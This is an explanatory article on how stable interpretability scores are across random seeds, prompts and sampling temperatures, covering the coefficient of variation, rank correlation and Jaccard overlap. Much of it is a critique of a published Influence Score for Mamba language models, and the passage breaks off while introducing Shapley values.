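# Testing whether interpretability scores are stable across runs, prompts and sampling temperatures

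## What an interpretability score is and how its stability is measured

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model gets from its input to its output. Many of its methods produce interpretability scores, which are numbers that indicate how much a token, layer, connection or feature matters to the model's behaviour, or how well a description of it fits. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Layers are the processing stages that the model applies in sequence, connections carry information between its components, and features are patterns in its internal activity that researchers try to match with a meaning. An attribution is a score that divides responsibility for one output among the parts of the input.

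Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris", and a method gives the five words of the prompt the invented scores 2, 30, 3, 60 and 5. Readers would usually conclude that "France" mattered most, "capital" about half as much, and the other words hardly at all. Per-layer scores rate the model's layers in the same way. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) computed both kinds of score for Mamba, a family of language models that carry information forward in a running hidden state, whereas most current models use a mechanism called attention. Their Influence Score for a token adds up the sizes of its effects on every output from its own position onward. In the smallest of their three models, the score averaged 19 in the early layers, 75 in the middle layers and 217 in the late layers.

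If a second computation gave "capital" 60 and "France" 30, the first reading would have been an accident. A stability test changes something, computes the score again and measures how much the score differs. Published tests vary in what they change and how they measure the difference.

### What can change between two runs

A run is one complete computation of a score. Five things commonly differ between runs, and the same amount of disagreement between scores means something different depending on which of them changed.

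- The explainer's random seed. Many methods estimate their scores from random samples because the exact answer costs too much. SHAP credits each input feature with its average contribution over many combinations of the other features. An exact result needs 2^(d−1) combinations per feature when there are d features, which is 32,768 for a model with 16. In practice SHAP works from a sample, and it fills in the features it leaves out from a set of background examples, often a random one. A new seed means a new sample, while the model, the input and the prediction stay as they were. Disagreement is then noise in the measurement.
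- The sampled text. A language model usually draws its answer at random, token by token. Mabrok and Zafari average their score over the prompt and the newly written tokens together, so a different continuation can change the average even if the scoring code contains no randomness.
- The prompt. A researcher can reword a question and score it again. Some disagreement may then be correct: if the model really processes the two wordings differently, an accurate score has to differ too.
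- The data set. Many scores are averages over a large number of inputs, and other inputs give another average. A researcher can collect new ones or use the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on data sets drawn with replacement from the original, so that some inputs appear several times and others drop out.
- The trained model. Training the same design again from another random start gives different internal weights, often with much the same accuracy. A difference in scores may be a true difference between two models.

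The data set is perhaps the least obvious item here. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) explains why it belongs, using circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that researchers believe carry out a given task. To score a connection, Méloux and colleagues replace its activity on the original prompt with its activity on a corrupted version of that prompt and record how the model's output changes. This number can be exact for a single pair of prompts, but researchers want the average over all pairs of the relevant kind. Nobody can compute that average, so they estimate it from a finite data set, which introduces sampling error. Méloux and colleagues rerun the whole procedure on 100 bootstrap data sets to see how large that error is.

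Researchers also choose settings, such as whether to combine scores with a mean or a median and how to corrupt the prompt. Variation from these choices is counted separately from random variation, but it can be large. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores for machine-written feature descriptions to choices in the scoring pipeline.

The natural way to separate the sources of variation is to change one and hold the others fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two seeds for this, a model seed that controls training and an explainer seed that controls the background sample. Each result applies only to the source that was changed. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), an audit of model explanations in multi-year field trials, repeated one weighting stage of its analysis with five seeds while holding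 the regression coefficients fixed. For 2019, the two similarity values being compared were 0.777 ± 0.016 and 0.870 ± 0.006, in the same order for all five seeds. This is decent evidence that the weighting seed does not determine which value is higher, but it does not show whether the order would hold if the coefficients also varied.

The repeated-run test matters only for nondeterministic methods, as the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) points out in its description of the test. A deterministic method returns the same numbers for the same text and model, so perfect agreement between its runs shows only that the computation is repeatable. The same is true of a random method if the researcher forgot to change the seed between runs.

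### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature is the setting that flattens or sharpens a language model's next-token probabilities before the draw. At each step the model produces one number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities by the rule

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. For any other temperature, raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 that means squaring them (0.36, 0.09, 0.01) and dividing by the total, 0.46.

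| Temperature | "Paris" | "a" | "located" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |

Temperature changes how often the model picks an unlikely token, but not how the tokens rank by probability. For example, "located" is about nine times as probable at T = 2 as at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Paris" approaches 1.

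Temperature affects only how the model samples each next token. If the model reads the same text at two temperatures, its internal activity is identical, and so is any score computed from that activity. Temperature can change such a score only by changing the text the model writes, so a temperature test is a special case of varying the sampled text. Scores computed from the temperature-adjusted probabilities themselves are an exception. At very low temperatures, a temperature test is easy to pass because the model writes nearly the same answer every time.

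### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean:

CV = s / |x̄|

Here x̄ is the mean of one token's score over n runs, and s is the sample standard deviation, computed with n − 1. If "France" scores 57, 60 and 63 in three runs, then s is 3, the mean is 60 and the CV is 5%. The CV is useful mainly because the unit cancels. Interpretability methods have no common unit, and the CV allows the variability of a score in the hundreds to be compared with that of a score in the thousandths.

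With few runs, the CV is too low on average. For normally distributed data, NIST's reference page *Coefficient of Variation* corrects this by multiplying the CV by 1 + 1/(4n), where n is the number of runs. This raises the estimate by 12.5% for two runs and 5% for five. *Large Underestimation of Intraspecific Trait Variation and Its Improvements* derives the same correction and warns that it may do poorly when the data are not normal.

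Imprecision is the bigger worry. For normal data *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (2019) gives a large-sample variance of CV²(½ + CV²). Dividing by n and taking the root yields an approximate standard error:

SE ≈ CV × √((½ + CV²) / n)

A CV of 10% estimated from five runs has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a small CV takes about 50 runs. Hwang and colleagues use five, and Mabrok and Zafari use ten per category of prompt. Occasional extreme runs increase the standard error, because the general formula for it depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For symmetric data with a kurtosis of 9, the standard error of a small CV is about twice what it is for normally distributed data, which have a kurtosis of 3.

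The CV expresses variation as a share of the mean, so it makes sense only if zero means "none" and the mean is well above zero. Many attributions are signed: a positive score marks a token that pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative score marks one that pushed it away. Their mean can therefore be close to zero, and more runs cannot fix this. For example, if a token scores −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.00 over five runs, the mean is 0.002, the standard deviation is 0.019 and the CV is about 960%. If the 0.03 were 0.02, the mean would be exactly zero and the CV would be undefined. A second token that scores 0.8 higher in every run has the same standard deviation, but its CV is only 2.4%. The first token's CV is so much larger mainly because that token hardly affects the answer.

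Taking absolute values first does not solve the problem. Scores of +0.5 and −0.5 would then have a CV of zero, even though the token is scored as helping in one run and hindering in the other.

The two tokens also show that the CV is unreliable for any score with an arbitrary zero. Adding a constant c to every score shifts the mean but doesn't change s, so the CV becomes s / |x̄ + c|, and a large enough c makes it arbitrarily small. Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020), in *On the use of the coefficient of variation to quantify and compare*, found biologists using the CV on such scores often enough that they set out which types of scale allow it. Their classification applies fairly directly to interpretability scores.

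| Kind of score | Type of scale | Is the CV meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an effect, never negative (the Influence Score) | Ratio | Yes |
| Signed attribution (a SHAP value) | Signed ratio | Only if the values share a sign and the mean is well away from zero |
| Log-probability | Difference | No |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | Ordinal | No |
| Proportion (share of inputs a circuit gets right) | Absolute | With care |

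The coefficient of variation (CV) of a proportion depends on whether it is calculated from the match rate or the error rate. If a circuit matches the full model on 90% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 2 points over runs, the CV of its match rate is 2.2%. Its error rate is 10% with the same standard deviation, so the CV of its error rate is 20%. Méloux and colleagues report the CV of the error, which makes a good circuit look less stable than the CV of the match rate would.

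Comparing two CVs can mislead even on a proper ratio scale. Pélabon and colleagues stress that the CV is independent of the mean only if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, and that researchers rarely check this. In the smallest Mamba model, for example, the mean is 19 in the early layers and 217 in the late layers. If run-to-run noise were 5 points at every depth (a made-up figure), the CV would be 26% in the early layers and 2.3% in the late layers, so the late layers would look more than ten times as stable even though the noise was the same.

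Where the CV does not apply, a researcher can report the standard deviation in the score's own units or compare it with the differences between tokens. The intraclass correlation (ICC), one such comparison, is the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between items (here, tokens).

### Rank correlation and its two uses

Spearman's rank correlation, rho, ignores the sizes of the scores and keeps their order. Rank the tokens in each run from lowest to highest, take the difference d between each token's two ranks, and compute

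rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is now the number of tokens. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Adding a constant to every score in a run, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nothing.

Tied tokens share the average of the ranks they occupy. SOWISO's *Association and Correlation* notes that the formula above is a shortcut that holds only without ties. In general, rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient of the two sets of ranks. One or two ties make little difference, but interpretability scores are often sparse, with most entries tied at zero. Suppose six features score (9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in one run and (0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the other. The five zeros in each run share rank 3. The shortcut gives a rho of 0.49, which looks like moderate agreement, but the correct value is −0.20.

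Kendall's tau is a common alternative to Spearman's rho. It counts the pairs of tokens that two runs rank in the same order, subtracts the number of pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho. For example, if two runs rank four tokens identically except that two neighbours are swapped, rho is 0.80 and tau is 0.67.

Stability tests use rho in two ways. The first compares the scores of the same tokens in two runs, and a stable method should have a rho near 1. The second correlates the values of a setting that the researcher controls, such as temperature, with the average score at each value. Here rho detects drift, so a researcher who believes that temperature does not affect the score hopes for a rho near 0. Mabrok and Zafari use rho in this second way, with five temperatures. A rho of 0.1 could therefore be a failure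 or a success, depending on which comparison it describes.

Agreement between two runs can only be measured on items that appear in both. If the model writes a different answer in each run, the generated tokens have no counterparts, so only the prompt tokens can be compared.

As a test of drift, rho detects only trends that keep going in one direction, and it does not measure the size of the change. Average scores of 300, 150, 100, 150 and 300 at five rising temperatures give a rho of exactly 0, even though the middle score is a third of the scores at the ends. Scores of 100.0, 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 and 100.4 give a rho of 1, even though the drift is negligible (the CV is 0.16%). Rho therefore needs to be reported with the size of the change. With only five settings, it also needs an exact significance test, because chance alone often produces large values.

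### Where the CV and rho disagree

The CV and rho can give opposite verdicts on the same runs. Here are two pairs of runs, each with four tokens.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second run | 106, 104, 102, 100 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| CV of each token | 4.1%, 1.4%, 1.4%, 4.1% | 47% for all four |
| CV of the run's average score | 0% | 47% |
| rho | −1 | 1 |

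In pair A, the scores are all about 103 and none changes by more than 6 points between runs, so the CVs are tiny. But the scores are so close together that these small changes reverse the order of the tokens. The rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and rho is 1 − 120/60 = −1. In pair B, every score doubles in the second run, so each token's standard deviation is 47% of its mean, but the order stays the same.

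Which pair counts as stable depends on what the scores are for. Someone deciding which token to examine first can use pair B but would be badly misled by pair A. The reverse is true for someone comparing the overall level of a score between two models. Averaging over tokens before computing the CV also hides the change in pair A. Both runs average 103, so the CV of the average is zero even though the ranking has reversed. Hwang and colleagues similarly point out that the distance between two sets of attributions can be small even when their top features differ.

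The CV depends on where the score's zero point is. Subtracting 99 from every score in pair A raises its CVs to 106% and 35%, and adding 100 to every score in pair B lowers its CVs to between 0.7% and 2.7%. Rho stays at −1 and 1. If the zero point is set by convention, the CV cannot show which pair is more stable, and a low CV is weak evidence of stability.

### Overlap among the top-ranked parts

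Many people who read an attribution look only at the first few entries. The Jaccard index suits this case. It divides the size of the overlap of two sets by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two top-three lists that share two tokens have an index of 2/4, or 0.5, and two that share one token have an index of 1/5, or 0.2. Hwang and colleagues compare the top features of SHAP explanations using the distance 1 − J, which is 0 for identical sets. The index is close to the only choice for circuits, because a circuit either contains a connection or does not. Méloux and colleagues use it to compare their circuits.

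Rho and the Jaccard index can also differ widely, because rho gives every position the same weight. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens. If the second run swaps the top three with the next three, rho is 0.96, but the Jaccard index of the top three is 0. If it instead keeps the top three in place and shuffles the other 17 at random, the Jaccard index is 1 and rho averages about 0.39. This second case is common with long prompts, where most tokens have scores near zero and their order is mostly noise.

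The Jaccard index depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. If only the top three tokens are kept, a change in score from 0.501 to 0.499 can push a token out of the set. Circuit-finding methods that keep every connection above a threshold have the same weakness on a much larger scale. The agreement expected by chance also depends on how many items there are to choose from. Two random choices of three features out of eight have an average Jaccard index of 0.26, while for three tokens out of a hundred the average is about 0.02. An index of 0.3 is therefore barely above chance in the first case but well above it in the second.

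Five runs give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs share runs, so they are not independent observations, as Hwang and colleagues note. An average over ten pairs therefore rests on less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Researchers also often rank scores by absolute value, which helps find what matters but hides cases where a token's score flips from strongly positive to strongly negative. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* ranks by absolute importance for both rho and a top-five Jaccard index, and reports agreement of signs separately. It also cautions against counting its measures as replications of one result, since each captures a different notion of agreement.

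### Reliability and faithfulness

The CV, rho (in its first role) and the Jaccard index all measure reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes, and it requires a different kind of test. For a circuit, Méloux and colleagues run the circuit by itself and count the inputs on which its answer differs from the full model's. A method can be reliable without being faithful. For example, scoring every token by its number of letters would give a CV of zero and a rho of 1 over any number of seeds, for any model, but would explain nothing about what the model computes. Unreliability still counts against a method, because if two seeds rank the same tokens in opposite orders for the same model and input, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

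## The temperature test of the Influence Score on Mamba models

Mabrok and Zafari computed their Influence Score at five sampling temperatures, reported the result as a rank correlation, and concluded that temperature hardly affects the score. They may be right, but five data points are too few to show it, and temperature is an odd thing to vary for a score of this kind.

### How Mamba carries information forward

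Each layer of a Mamba model keeps its own hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length that summarises the text so far, and updates it one token at a time. If x_t is the layer's input at token t, h_t the state and y_t the output, the rule is

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here Ā_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B̄_t sets how strongly the new token affects the state, and C_t sets how the layer computes its output from the state. A real layer runs many copies of this rule in parallel.

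Older models of this type used the same Ā, B̄ and C for every token. *Mamba* (Albert Gu and Tri Dao, 2023) introduced a layer that computes B, C and a step size Δ from each token. The layer then sets Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and, in the usual approximation, B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. Since A is negative, Ā lies between 0 and 1. With A = −1, a Δ of 3 keeps 5% of the old state and adds the new token strongly, while a Δ of 0.05 keeps 95% of the old state and adds little of the new one. Gu and Dao give the filler word "um" as an example of something a model could learn to skip this way.

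### Direct and propagated influence

The state rule contains only multiplication and addition, so it is possible to follow one token through it. Token k enters the state as B̄_k x_k. The next step multiplies this by Ā_{k+1}, the step after that by Ā_{k+2}, and so on, until C_j turns what is left into part of output j. The effect of token k on output j is therefore x_k multiplied by

C_j Ā_j Ā_{j−1} … Ā_{k+1} B̄_k

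Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this expression in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and pointed out that it serves as an attention weight, measuring how much output j depends on token k.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, reached almost the same expression from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They were working on image classifiers, where the "tokens" are patches of a picture. At first they measured each patch's effect on the final state alone. Because the Ā factors shrink whatever they multiply, early patches scored almost nothing, and the heat maps lit up in the corners of the image, where the model's scans begin and end. Mabrok and Zafari regarded this as an artefact. Their classifiers average the outputs over all patches before deciding, so the final state is not what the decision rests on. They therefore added up the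 sizes of a patch's effects on every output from its own position onward:

Influence(k) = ‖C_k B̄_k‖ + Σ_{j>k} ‖C_j (Ā_{j−1} … Ā_{k+1}) B̄_k‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Mabrok and Zafari call the term before the plus sign the direct influence and the sum after it the propagated influence.

Their language-model paper uses the same formula and repeats the argument about averaging. That argument doesn't apply here, because a language model predicts each next token from the output at the current position, without averaging. The sum is still a reasonable measure of a token's total effect on everything the layer outputs from that position on, but this is broader than the token's effect on a single prediction, such as "Paris".

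The formula also differs slightly from the expression that Ali and colleagues derived. Its product stops one factor short, at Ā_{j−1}, so it overstates every propagated effect by one step of forgetting. The error seems to come from mixing two conventions, one in which a token enters the state before the layer computes its output and one in which it enters afterwards.

A more basic limitation is that the derivation treats Ā, B̄ and C as fixed, although Mamba computes them from the tokens. Replacing "France" with "Spain" would change Δ, B and C at that position as well as x. The formula leaves those changes out, so it only approximates the effect of changing the token.

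### The backward recurrence and where it departs from the formula

Working out every pair of tokens separately would take time proportional to the square of the text's length. Mabrok and Zafari instead go through the text backwards, keeping a running total P of the weight that all later outputs give to the state. The last token has only its direct influence. For each earlier token k, the algorithm updates P and then computes the score:

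P ← C_{k+1} + Ā_{k+1} P

score(k) = |C_k B_k| + B_k P

Expanding P gives back the products in the formula, so one backward pass is enough.

The algorithm that Mabrok and Zafari publish for language models differs slightly from this formula because it takes the absolute value of every entry of B and C before summing. It does the same for Ā, which changes nothing because an exponential is always positive. Suppose a token raises an output by 0.5 through one entry of the state and lowers it by 0.5 through another. The net effect is zero, and so is the formula's value, but the algorithm returns 1. Taking absolute values this early can raise a score but never lower it, and the increase is largest for tokens whose effects cancel.

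The other departure probably matters more. The algorithm uses B before it is multiplied by Δ, whereas the algorithm in *X-VMamba* used the product, B̄. The model uses Δ_k to control how much of token k it takes in. With the unmultiplied B, token k's score in a layer does not depend on Δ_k, because the decay factors in the sum start at token k + 1.

A small invented example shows how much this can change. The text has three tokens, the state is a single number, and A = −1 and B = C = 1 throughout. The model gives the tokens step sizes of 1, 0.05 and 0.5, so the values of Ā are 0.37, 0.95 and 0.61.

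| Token | Δ | Effect in the recurrence | Published formula | Published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 2.53 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| "um" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The algorithm starts with "is" and gives it a score of 1. P then becomes 1, so "um" scores 1 + 1 = 2. P next becomes 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95, so "France" scores 2.95. The algorithm would rank "um" above "is" on every repetition, even though "um" has almost no effect on the model's output.

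It is not entirely clear which version produced the published numbers. When describing their experiments, Mabrok and Zafari say the score comes from "feature perturbation and gradient attribution", but the algorithm includes neither.

### Five temperatures and three correlations

Mabrok and Zafari tested three Mamba models: mamba-130m, with 130 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), mamba-2.8b, with 2.8 billion, and mamba-2.8b-slimpj, which is the same size but was trained on SlimPajama, a filtered collection of text. Each model received the prompt "The capital of France is" and generated up to 30 more tokens at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. The score for each temperature is the mean over all tokens in the prompt and continuation. Spearman's rho between temperature and score was 0.0 for mamba-130m, 0.7 for mamba-2.8b and −0.3 for mamba-2.8b-slimpj.

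Mabrok and Zafari conclude from these values that the score is "largely insensitive to sampling stochasticity". They add that larger models show a mild positive correlation with temperature, and suggest that this reflects greater adaptability. They therefore treat the 0.7 as both a sign of stability and a real trend. The other large model, at −0.3, does not fit the trend.

With only five scores, an exact permutation test can be done by counting. The scores can fall in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, each equally likely if temperature has no effect on the score. The p-value is the share of those orders whose rho is at least as far from zero as the observed rho. The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores.

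| Size of rho | Orders at least this extreme | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 of 120 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 10 of 120 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 120 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 28 of 120 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 82 of 120 | 0.68 |

With five data points, unrelated values produce a rho of at least 0.7 in either direction almost a quarter of the time. Across three independent models, the chance that at least one reaches this level is about 55%, so there is no good reason to believe in a trend for mamba-2.8b.

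There is also no good reason to believe the score is stable. The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the scores are perfectly ordered by temperature, so the test would miss most real trends. Suppose the score truly rose by one standard deviation of its run-to-run noise at each of the four temperature steps, a substantial drift of four standard deviations in total. If the noise is normally distributed, any single step would show an increase with a probability of 76%, and all four would do so at most a third of the time. Researchers who ran this test would usually find no significant trend, and might report that the score was insensitive to temperature.

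Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. The usual approximation transforms rho to ½ ln((1 + rho)/(1 − rho)), which has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), or 0.71 for five points, and then converts the ends of the interval back. The 95% interval for mamba-130m's rho of 0.0 runs from about −0.9 to 0.9. The interval is about −0.5 to 0.98 for the rho of 0.7, and about −0.9 to 0.8 for the rho of −0.3. The approximation is rough with so few points, but it is precise enough here. The data are compatible with a strong rise in the score, a strong fall, or neither.

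### Failing to find a trend and showing that there is none

This mistake is common. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Unsurprising data may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one.

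Halsey illustrates this with invented heart rates of deer that are walking or rutting. The comparison gives p = 0.245, close to the value for mamba-2.8b. He decides beforehand that a difference below 10 beats a minute does not matter. If the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin, he can conclude that any difference is negligible. If it extends past the margin, the data are inconclusive. The ordinary test is non-significant in both cases. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning.

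Mabrok and Zafari set no such margin. A rho near zero could not have shown that the score stayed within one, because rho doesn't measure how far the score moved. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that effects of exactly zero are rare, so usually only their direction and size need to be determined. This seems right for temperature, because a model writes different text at 1.5 than at 0.3, and an identical average score would be a coincidence. A user of the score needs to know whether it moves by 1% or by 40%.

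They say they will report a mean, a standard deviation and a coefficient of variation (CV) for every experimental condition, and use the CV to indicate stability. But the text gives no CV for any experiment, and for temperature it gives only the three correlations. A chart plots the temperature means for one of the models.

### Temperature acts only through the text

Temperature is not in the formula or the algorithm, so the Influence Score of a fixed text cannot depend on it. The experiment therefore compared five different texts. The prompt has about five tokens, so most of each average comes from tokens the model generated. Even the prompt tokens' scores can change between runs, because their propagated influence depends on the C and Ā of all later tokens. Only their direct influence has to stay the same, because Mamba processes tokens from left to right, before any continuation of the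 prompt exists.

A different random draw at the same temperature would also change the text, so testing whether temperature matters requires comparing the differences between temperatures with the differences between draws at one temperature. Mabrok and Zafari do not report the spread within a temperature, and they probably could not have done so. One of their charts shows a total of 195 runs. At ten runs per condition, the other five experiments account for 190 of them (50, 30, 30, 30 and 50), which leaves five runs, one for each temperature. If mamba-2.8b scored higher at 1.5 than at 0.3, the cause could have been either the temperature or the random draw of 30 tokens.

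The sampling settings also weakened the test a little. Mabrok and Zafari set the top-p cutoff to 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This cutoff tends to remove the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise let through.

### One table read in two ways

The prompt experiment has more data. Mabrok and Zafari compared five types of prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with ten runs for each type and up to 40 new tokens per run. The last three rows are calculated from their means.

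| Prompt type | mamba-130m | mamba-2.8b | mamba-2.8b-slimpj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 127 | 214 | 292 |
| Creative | 112 | 205 | 300 |
| Technical | 116 | 194 | 279 |
| Factual | 112 | 193 | 271 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 190 | 273 |
| Mean of the five | 113.4 | 199.2 | 283.0 |
| Standard deviation | 9.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| CV | 8.5% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

In their results, Mabrok and Zafari write that influence "increased systematically with prompt reasoning complexity" in all three models, and that creative and reasoning prompts consistently scored highest. In their discussion, they call the same scores "remarkably stable across all five task categories" and describe Mamba's influence mechanism as a "stable generalist". As evidence, they cite the ratio of the highest-scoring prompt type's score to the lowest, which is 1.13 for mamba-2.8b and 1.11 for mamba-2.8b-slimpj. They leave out mamba-130m,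 where the ratio is 1.27.

The two readings do not strictly contradict each other, because an effect can be both systematic and small. But judging either one requires the spread among the ten runs of each type, which the table does not include. The average of ten runs has about a third of the standard deviation of a single run (1/√10). For mamba-2.8b, a standard deviation of 32 between single runs, or 16% of the mean, could produce the whole spread of the five averages by chance. If the actual standard deviation is 5, the differences between types are real, but if it is 40, there is no sign of an effect of prompt type in that model.

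Agreement between models offers some indirect evidence. The two larger models' rankings of the types are almost identical (rho = 0.8), differing only in the order of reasoning and creative at the top and of factual and ambiguous at the bottom. With five items again, the permutation test gives p = 0.13. The smallest model's ranking agrees about as well with that of mamba-2.8b (0.82) but less well with that of mamba-2.8b-slimpj (0.41). It also contradicts the claim about creative prompts, which rank below technical ones and level with factual ones.

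Even a reliable ordering might reflect prompt length rather than reasoning. The score adds up effects on all later outputs, so its average tends to rise with the length of the text. One ambiguous prompt, "The bank is", has three tokens, while one reasoning prompt, "If all humans are mortal, and Socrates is human, then", has about twelve. If every token had the same B and C and the state kept 95% of its content at each step, the nine extra tokens would raise the average score by about 9%, which is most of the 13% gap between reasoning and ambiguous prompts in mamba-2.8b. Mabrok and Zafari do not report adjusting for length.

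The CV falls from 8.5% to 4.4% as model size increases because the mean grows faster than the standard deviation, which rises slightly from 9.7 to 12.5. If anything, this rise suggests that larger models treat different prompts less evenly.

### The other four experiments

Mabrok and Zafari also compared scores across layers, word types, text positions and damaged versions of a prompt. Late layers scored 11.4 times as high as early ones in mamba-130m, 6.7 times in mamba-2.8b and 6.3 times in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. They infer that the later layers perform most of the demanding computation.

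This inference is shaky because the score depends on how a layer's weights are scaled. If we doubled C in one layer, along with the small term that lets the input bypass the state, and halved the weights of the linear step that follows, the model would compute exactly the same function, but that layer's score would double. So a layer's high score may reflect the scale its weights happened to have after training. This problem affects comparisons between layers or models, but not between two prompts in one model.

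Comparisons between models are important to Mabrok and Zafari because they present the average score as a proxy for a model's capacity and propose that it grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They support this with three models, two of which have the same number of parameters but average scores that differ by 42% in the prompt experiment.

The paper's results on word types conflict. One passage reports that content words, such as nouns, outscored function words, such as "the", in all three models, but the abstract reports that they did so only in mamba-2.8b-slimpj.

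The average score of the generated tokens was between 0.75 and 0.97 times that of the prompt tokens. Mabrok and Zafari take this as a sign that the model correctly treats the user's prompt as the main driver of its output. But the formula is biased towards that result, because an early token has more later outputs to affect and the last token has none. They also found higher average scores when the critical information was at the end of the prompt than at the beginning (282 against 254 in mamba-2.8b-slimpj), and concluded that the last tokens have the most influence. But those averages cover every token in the text, so they cannot show which tokens were responsible.

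The damaged prompts come closest to a second stability test. Typing errors raised mamba-130m's score by 6.2%, while the various changes lowered mamba-2.8b-slimpj's score by 2% to 7%. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the rise as confusion and the fall as a robust model ignoring noise. But a rise of 6% and a fall of up to 7% indicate about the same stability, and the score alone gives no reason to consider a fall healthier.

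### The case for the score

The idea behind the Influence Score is better than these experiments make it look. Mamba has no attention weights to inspect. Gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, can become unstable over long texts, and deleting tokens one at a time requires a new run of the model for each. The Influence Score needs one ordinary pass through the model and one backward sweep. It uses no random sampling and has no settings to tune, so it is the same every time on a fixed text. It also gives a separate value for every layer, which shows where in the model a token's influence is concentrated.

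In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari go further and call the method "faithful by construction" because it uses the model's own matrices. This argument is fair for the recurrence, provided the algorithm follows the formula, but much weaker for the model as a whole, and they concede most of the reasons. They analyse each layer separately and leave out the gate (a set of factors that scales the layer's output up or down), the normalisation steps and the connections that carry information around a layer. *MambaLRP*, which adapts another explanation method to Mamba, likewise identifies components of the architecture that make explanations unfaithful.

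*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) provides some experimental evidence on how much the omitted parts matter. It compares the recurrence-only weights that Ali and colleagues had derived with a version that also includes the gate and a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours. Wolf and colleagues masked growing portions of an image and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. With the simplest recurrence-only method, the area was 17.3% when they first masked the pixels ranked most relevant and 34.0% when they first masked those ranked least relevant, so the recurrence does carry information about what the model uses. With the gate and convolution included, the gap widened to 13.3% against 47.7%. In language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the fuller version improved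 results by more than 10% in their pruning test.

This evidence supports the formula more than the algorithm, because the weights in those tests keep their signs and include Δ. Mabrok and Zafari report no test of this kind for the Influence Score. They could delete "France" from the prompt in one run and "The" in another, then check whether deleting the token with the higher score changes the model's prediction more.

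## Token attributions computed from sampled answers

Some attributions depend on sampling much more directly than the Influence Score does. To compute them, a researcher removes parts of the prompt, has the model answer the rest, and scores the removed parts by how much the answer changed. Because the answers are sampled, a second run gives different scores for the same prompt and model. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how this affects the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates.

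### The Shapley value of a symptom

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the players are features of the prompt and a coalition is any subset of them. The payoff v(S) is a number describing the model's output when the prompt contains only the features in coalition S. With n features, the value of feature i is a weighted average of what i adds to every coalition that lacks it:

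φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single features, and 1/3 for the pair.

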